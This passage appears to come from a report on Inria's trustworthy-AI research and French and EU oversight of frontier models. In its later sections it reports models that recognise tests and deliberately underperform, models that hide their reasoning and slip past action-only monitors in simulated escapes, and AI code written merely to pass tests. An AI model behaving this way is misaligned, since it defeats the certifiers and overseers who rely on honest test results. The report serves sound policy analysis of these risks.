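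De Palma and colleagues use verification to find explanations that come with a guarantee: as long as the pixels in the explanation stay the same, the network's answer will not change, however the other pixels vary within a chosen limit. Their program takes the pixels one by one and uses a verifier to check whether the answer could change if that pixel varied too. If the verifier proves that it could not, the pixel is irrelevant within the limit and remains free to vary in later steps. If the verifier finds a change that alters the answer, the pixel belongs in the explanation.

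On large networks, the verifier often runs out of time before it can decide about a pixel. The earlier definition put every undecided pixel in the explanation and held it fixed from then on, which produced large explanations of little use. The new definition marks these pixels as unknown and lets them keep varying. This widens the search and makes it much easier to find changes that alter the network's answer.

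The researchers tested both definitions on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, using the 17-million-parameter network. With the earlier definition, computing an explanation took almost four hours per image and produced one of 452 pixels, but found no change that altered the answer. With the new definition, it took about 74 minutes and produced an explanation of 457 pixels. The verifier found a change that altered the answer for 207 of those pixels and marked the rest as unknown. These figures are averages over only three images, because even the faster method is slow.

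This is real progress on honesty because the user can now separate what the verifier established from what it failed to settle. It is less clear that anyone could use the result. An explanation that includes more than half of a small image is a poor summary of why a network chose one digit over another, and a chest scan has thousands of times as many pixels. The guarantee also covers only which inputs matter, not how the network combines them.

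### Privacy as a measurable limit

For Sportisse, privacy was a matter of control over data and of technical means to enforce the law. Differential privacy is one such means, and it turns a vague promise into a number. The idea is that a published result should be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of results S,

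P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about a single person from the result.

Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have the lung disease, and chooses ε = 0.1. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the hospital adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε = 10. If the true count is 1,000, the published figure will be within 30 of it about 95% of the time. If one of those patients had stayed away, the true count would have been 999, and the probability of any published result would have changed by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. An employer who already knew about the other 999 patients would learn almost nothing about the last one from the published figure.

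The loss of accuracy matters more for small groups. An error of 30 hardly matters in a count of 1,000, but it makes a count of four useless, so the method serves people with rare diseases badly. Privacy losses also add up. If the hospital published a fresh count of the same patients every day for a month, the total ε would be 3 and the factor would be about 20. The guarantee covers only what a result reveals about an individual through that person's own data. A study can show that smokers are more likely to get lung cancer, and an insurer can use that against a smoker who took no part in it.

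The hospital's patients also have to trust it with the true data. If 1,000 people instead each added noise of scale 10 to their own answer before sending it, they would not need to trust anyone, but the typical error in the total would be about 30 times larger. Edwige Cyffers and Aurélien Bellet of Inria's Magnet team proposed an intermediate scheme in *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* (2022). Participants pass a running result from one to another, and each sees only the messages that reach them. Cyffers and Bellet proved that for tasks such as sums and histograms, this can be far more accurate than having everyone add full noise, and often about as accurate as using a trusted centre. The gain depends on each participant's limited view, so it shrinks if participants secretly pool what they have seen.

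Differential privacy is hard to reconcile with certifying a whole chain of data and algorithms. The certifier of the hospital's model would want to examine individual scans to find mislabelled ones, but differential privacy is meant to avoid revealing individual records. The certifier would probably need confidential access to the raw data, with noise added only to what the hospital publishes.

### Auditing platforms from outside

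Proofs and verified explanations require access to the model, which owners of commercial platforms seldom give. Inria's Regalia project works without such access. Sportisse mentioned it in 2021 as an example of algorithms that monitor algorithms. The project began in 2020 under Benoît Rottembourg and, according to Inria, supplies algorithms, data and software to identify how platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. Public authorities, including the Cour des comptes, call on its expertise.

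An outside audit could test, for example, a booking site's claim that its ranking ignores whether a hotel has joined its paid partner scheme. Auditors could compare 400 pairs of hotels with the same price, rating and location, where only one hotel in each pair is a partner. If the claim is true, the partner should rank higher in 200 pairs, give or take 20. If it ranks higher in 260, chance is not a plausible explanation.

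The site's operator could still reply that partners cancel fewer bookings and that the ranking rewards reliability. To check this, the auditors would need data that only the operator has, or a regulator with the power to demand that data. The result would also apply only to the searches they tried and the version of the ranking then in use, and a platform that recognised the auditors' accounts could show them different results. Inria's description includes no findings from Regalia's audits, so it is hard to judge how often the project has overcome these problems. But an audit of this kind requires only a claim to test, not a specification of a good ranking, and can be done whatever the size of the model. It is probably the most practical of the methods described here for systems already in service.

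### An outside view of Inria

Hcéres, the French body that evaluates public research, sent a committee of nine experts to examine Inria's work from 2018 to 2022, which covers most of Sportisse's first years in charge. Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024) praises the scale of the institute's transformation and the quality of its results, but notes that much of the transformation was still incomplete. In his foreword to Inria's annual report, Sportisse wrote that Hcéres had stressed the relevance of Inria's strategy, the quality of its execution and the need for a long-term approach. He did not mention the unfinished work, but said that Hcéres' ten recommendations had served as a basis for the new contract with the state.

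None of the ten is specifically about trustworthy AI, but several are relevant to it. The committee wanted Inria to bring the humanities and social sciences into its research faster, because it thought France was late in treating digital technology as a social, legal and geopolitical matter as well as a technical one. Those disciplines have an obvious use in research on explanation. De Palma and colleagues can measure how many pixels their method leaves in an explanation, but finding out whether a radiologist makes better decisions with it would require a different kind of study.

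The committee also asked for a clear financial framework for Inria's support to public policy, which includes Regalia, and warned that the institute's ambitions should not exceed its resources. Since then, Inria has taken on the programme agency and a share in the national institute for AI evaluation. According to its annual report, its staff grew by more than 30% and its spending by more than 40% between 2018 and 2024, but its head of administration acknowledged that it still had to find a way to finance that growth.

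## The French AI evaluation institute and the most capable models, 2025 and 2026

INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, is Inria's closest link to frontier risk, the risk that the most capable general-purpose models cause severe harm through misuse or loss of human control. The French government launched it on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris AI summit. It brings together four public bodies: Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, the centre of expertise on digital regulation that works with Inria's Regalia project. The state's general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE) steer it together.

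INESIA has no legal personality. Two of Inria's AI managers said in their 2025 interview that the state had not created a new entity and Inria had already been working on the subject with the other three members for over a year. This made INESIA quick to set up, but it cannot employ testers or sign contracts in its own name. A developer willing to hand over an unreleased model would have to reach an agreement with one of the four members.

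When the government launched INESIA, it gave the institute three tasks: analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting the application of AI regulation, and evaluating the performance and reliability of models. Its members have more experience of evaluating models than of analysing national security risks. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems over 15 years, though much of that work predates today's general-purpose models. According to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026), ANSSI faces heavy demand to assess systems that contain AI, and has put out a tender for a second opinion on how it plans to evaluate them.

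Inria's part is mainly research. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, its deputy chief executive for science, spoke on 2 April 2026 at a hearing of Opecst, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. According to the record of the hearing, *Où va l'IA* (2026), he called the evaluation of models and their safety a very open subject that now falls to INESIA. He said INESIA was contributing to an evaluation programme that Inria's programme agency had just launched. This appears to be the €13.5 million programme that LaLIST reported in October, whose budget is less than a third of Confiance.ai's.

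Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* reported on 7 December 2026 that the national institute had published its first outputs that day, 22 months after its launch. The article said France was far behind the United States and China in creating models and was trying to have influence in AI safety instead.

INESIA is also France's contribution to a network that nine countries and the EU formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The British member had already done the same when it became the AI Security Institute.

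### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to particular uses of AI, such as reading a scan, while its duties for general-purpose models apply to the model itself. The heaviest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale and can harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

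Lawmakers needed a clear test for systemic risk, so the Act presumes it when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion fragments, comes to about 3 × 10^23, a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments comes to 3 × 10^25, three times the threshold. The measure is crude because it counts the computation used in training without measuring what the model can do. The European Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold, and a provider can argue that its model should not be classified as a systemic risk even if it exceeds the threshold.

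The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and intrusion. These duties have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice describes them in more detail and lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

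The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand access to a model for testing, restrict the model, or have it withdrawn from the European market. INESIA has none of these powers but can supply expertise to those who have them, which makes its access to the models important.

That access depends partly on Washington. Saillofest (2026), in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA*, reported in September that the US government was refusing to let the two companies submit their latest models to independent evaluation, and would be the first to see new ones. The same month, Gouin-Peyrot (2026), in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency had begun testing Anthropic's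 Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after getting access late. The American refusal cannot have excluded all outside evaluators for long, since the British institute published tests of two OpenAI models in December. But both episodes support Sportisse's view that trust and control are linked, because a country without leverage can check only what the supplier or its government allows.

### A system without a stated purpose

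The invented hospital's certificate relied on a known kind of input (chest scans), a right answer (whether the patient had the disease) and a measured detection rate (94% of cases found). Certification in Sportisse's sense needs all three. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of inputs, and its tasks often have no right answer. The model that drafts the hospital's letters can also write its scheduling software and look for security flaws in its network, though the model's developer may not have planned for it to look for flaws.

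Jean Ponce, a computer vision researcher at the École normale supérieure, told the April hearing that evaluating the largest models is bound to be very hard because they can perform such a wide range of unrelated tasks. He said the results of many of these tasks cannot be proved right, because creating an image has no correct answer and a translation cannot be verified.

One way to address this is to certify the application rather than the model. If the hospital uses a general-purpose model only to draft discharge letters, the system has a specific purpose again, and a certifier can count the errors in a thousand letters. The AI Act does this for high-risk uses, which preserves much of Sportisse's approach. But the certificate covers only the hospital's use of the model. It doesn't address the risk that someone else could use the same model to attack the hospital.

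Testing for dangerous abilities also differs from certification in that the tester wants to show that a model cannot do something, rather than that it succeeds often enough, and a run of failures proves little. If a model can break into a certain kind of network once in 200 attempts on average, a tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no break-in (0.995^20). An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting in.

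### Dangerous capabilities and behaviour under test

Sportisse did not speak at the 2026 hearing. In his known statements on trustworthy AI, he takes no position on dangerous capabilities, models that behave differently under test, loss of control or pauses in development. This does not show that he rejects those concerns, since his fullest answer was about medical algorithms and came before ChatGPT. He frames trustworthy AI as a matter of certifying the chain, keeping it under control and not smothering innovation, and that framing can be compared with frontier risk.

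The evidence on dangerous capabilities is strongest for hacking. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help. Euronews' *Deux modèles d’OpenAI réussissent en 5 h le test de piratage* (2026) put the time at five hours. The network had no defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the test does not show that they would break into a well-guarded company. But an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded, and this result did not require a specially trained hacking system.

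In April the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the government's advisory council on AI, responded to Anthropic's Mythos model in *IA & cybersécurité* (2026) and observed reactions to it ranging from panic to denial. ANSSI has published an opinion on what AI's recent advances in mathematics mean for cryptography. Mathematicians want models that can solve open problems, but the same ability may weaken the codes that protect bank transfers. Certification does not deal well with systems that become dangerous because they work better than expected.

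At the hearing, Arthur Grimonpont of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an independent French centre of expertise, discussed each of the systemic risks. He said that general-purpose models had reached an advanced level in virology, and that biosecurity experts thought AI had already made a man-made pandemic five times as likely. That figure is expert judgement about an event too rare to estimate from past cases, so it deserves less weight than the hacking results.

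Grimonpont also told the deputies and senators that some advanced models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform if they judge that a high score might prevent their deployment. Researchers have seen this at least under experimental conditions. It would undermine certification more than anything in Sportisse's account of the chain. For example, a regulator might require extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A model able to solve 70% could recognise the test and solve only 40%. Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the margin of error from about 10 points either way to about one, but the result would still centre on 40% instead of 70%.

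Certifiers faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleanly whenever they detected an emissions test. Researchers exposed it by measuring the cars on the road, and the remedy was to check behaviour in service. Sportisse advocated algorithms that monitor other algorithms in 2021 on the same principle, and this part of his framing transfers best to frontier models. But a model may learn to spot tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had written code that investigators could find.

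The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what that reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, this is evidence of ability and not of any wish to escape. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Regalia observes platforms from outside, without any view of reasoning, which suffices for a booking site's rankings because a ranking algorithm does not plan ways to evade its auditors.

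### Two meanings of control

Sportisse's *maîtrise* concerns who owns the technology, sets its standards and can change it. In discussions of frontier risk, loss of control means that nobody, including its owner, can reliably stop or correct a system. A model trained in Grenoble by a French company, on French data with French software, would satisfy every demand he made about sovereignty but could still act against its owner's instructions. The two ideas overlap in practice because a country that runs a system on its own machines can at least switch them off.

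Inria staff raised both meanings of control at the hearing. Gerbeau said that AI agents, which carry out complex tasks and act on the real world, raise many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. He did not say how serious he thought the danger was. Selma Souihel, deputy director of Inria's AI programme, spoke about the other kind of control. She argued that open-source software does not by itself make a country sovereign, because American or Chinese companies do most of the work on some of it. She said France should invest until the core developers are mainly in France or Europe. Her argument closely follows Sportisse's 2021 point about toolkits. She did not discuss frontier risk, but little can be inferred from that because her panel was about how companies adopt AI.

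### Withholding a model

Sportisse's framing allows for holding a system back, since the hospital does not use its model if the model fails certification. But that refusal is routine and concerns one use. With frontier models, the decision is whether to release a model at all, or even whether to continue training it, and the companies have mostly made that decision themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted an early version of Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear gain in finding them, so the company's caution had some basis. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use two months later, with added safeguards.

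The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is a public counterpart, but it applies mainly to models that reach the European market. The Commission has much less control over a model that a company keeps for its own use, even though a model can be stolen or misbehave before anyone sells it.

France has so far preferred commitments that companies will sign. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the Call set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), recognises that frontier models cross national borders.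 It also says its purpose is to lay the foundations for safe adoption, and calls the adoption of reliable AI a driver of progress. Even on frontier models, the French state argues, much as Sportisse did, that people will use AI they can trust.

Grimonpont went further and asked parliament to support a binding treaty, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, that would ban AI uses and capabilities with unacceptable cross-border risks. CeSIA had already helped launch an international call for such "red lines", which twelve Nobel laureates signed. He also wanted Europe to make its large AI investments conditional on safe and reliable systems. He rejected the companies' complaint about uncertain regulation, arguing that people should worry about uncertainty in the technology instead.

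Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who chairs the parliamentary office, took the opposite view and was convinced that nobody could stop AI. He favoured safeguards, especially against the plundering of personal data and breaches of copyright, but thought going further was unrealistic. When he recalled a film about an AI that ends up turning everything into paperclips, Grimonpont mentioned that CeSIA had co-produced it. The roboticist Raja Chatila replied that the film showed what a stupid AI could do, and Piednoir called it a caricature. Chatila had nonetheless opened the hearing by asking whether human control would always be possible, and had called work on AI safety very important.

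### What the two agendas share

Independent testing and proof serve both agendas, as Gerbeau's evidence shows. Gerbeau, Sportisse's deputy, told the hearing that the guarantees attached to AI models were still little developed, although people had been talking about trustworthy AI for years. He said there had been little progress in statistical AI, which includes language models, and that "nous sommes très loin du compte" (we are a very long way off). Sportisse had used the term trustworthy AI before the same parliament five years earlier. Gerbeau's assessment applies equally to diagnostic and frontier models.

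Gerbeau suggested coupling AI that writes software with proof assistants, programs that check each step of a mathematical argument. Nobody would then have to verify the model itself, which avoids the limits of proofs about large networks. If a language model writes the braking program for a train, the proof concerns only whether the program meets its specification, so it does not matter whether the model introduced errors by accident or to deceive its users. Gerbeau cited CompCert, a certified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) by a French team, and wanted to extend the approach to all critical software.

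Inria's *Améliorer mutuellement IA et méthodes formelles pour concevoir des systèmes fiables* (2026) describes FRAIME, a joint project with Mitsubishi Electric that began in September 2025. Many critical industrial systems do not use language models because the models lack proven reliability. The partners want to attach proofs to what AI produces and to use AI to make proof tools faster.

Laurent Simon, who holds a chair in trustworthy AI in Bordeaux, went furthest at the hearing, saying that he trusted only what had been proved. He warned that AI might write code just to pass its tests, as beginners do. The philosopher Daniel Andler thought Simon was reviving symbolic AI, the attempt to represent knowledge in formal rules, which had failed half a century before. Simon accepted that the whole world cannot be represented formally, but argued that a precise question sometimes can, such as which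 medicines interact. That seems right, but it also limits what the method can do. A proof can protect the train, but a proof assistant cannot check whether a system obeys the rule "do not help anyone build a weapon".

Another reply to frontier concerns is that present harms are real and need attention now. The 30 patients missed in the hypothetical hospital would be just as ill even if a more powerful model elsewhere might do something worse. Grimonpont, who did not treat present and frontier harms as rival concerns, began with the recommendation algorithms of social networks, simple systems that in his view already damage public debate and mental health. The two do compete for attention and money, however. Senator Corinne Narassiguin, who co-wrote the office's 2024 report on AI, observed that existential risks remained very present but that people had partly set them aside to concentrate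 on shorter-term ones.

Gerbeau and Grimonpont agreed that Europe should look for alternatives to ever-larger models, though for different reasons. Gerbeau argued that frugal methods reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. An Inria robotics team had found algorithms that could run on ordinary processors and cut costs by a factor of a hundred. Grimonpont thought Europe should stay out of the race and set the world's standards instead. Neither approach alone would make American or Chinese models safer, and Grimonpont's depends on those countries accepting European rules.

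INESIA has drawn Inria into questions that Sportisse did not raise in his 2021 framing. Inria's evaluation work now falls under INESIA, which the state's defence secretariat helps to steer, and AI has moved up the state's agenda. Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* that the president devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October 2026. She also noted that, nearly two years after the EU's deadline, the Assemblée nationale had still not debated in full session the cybersecurity bill that would impose security duties on French companies.
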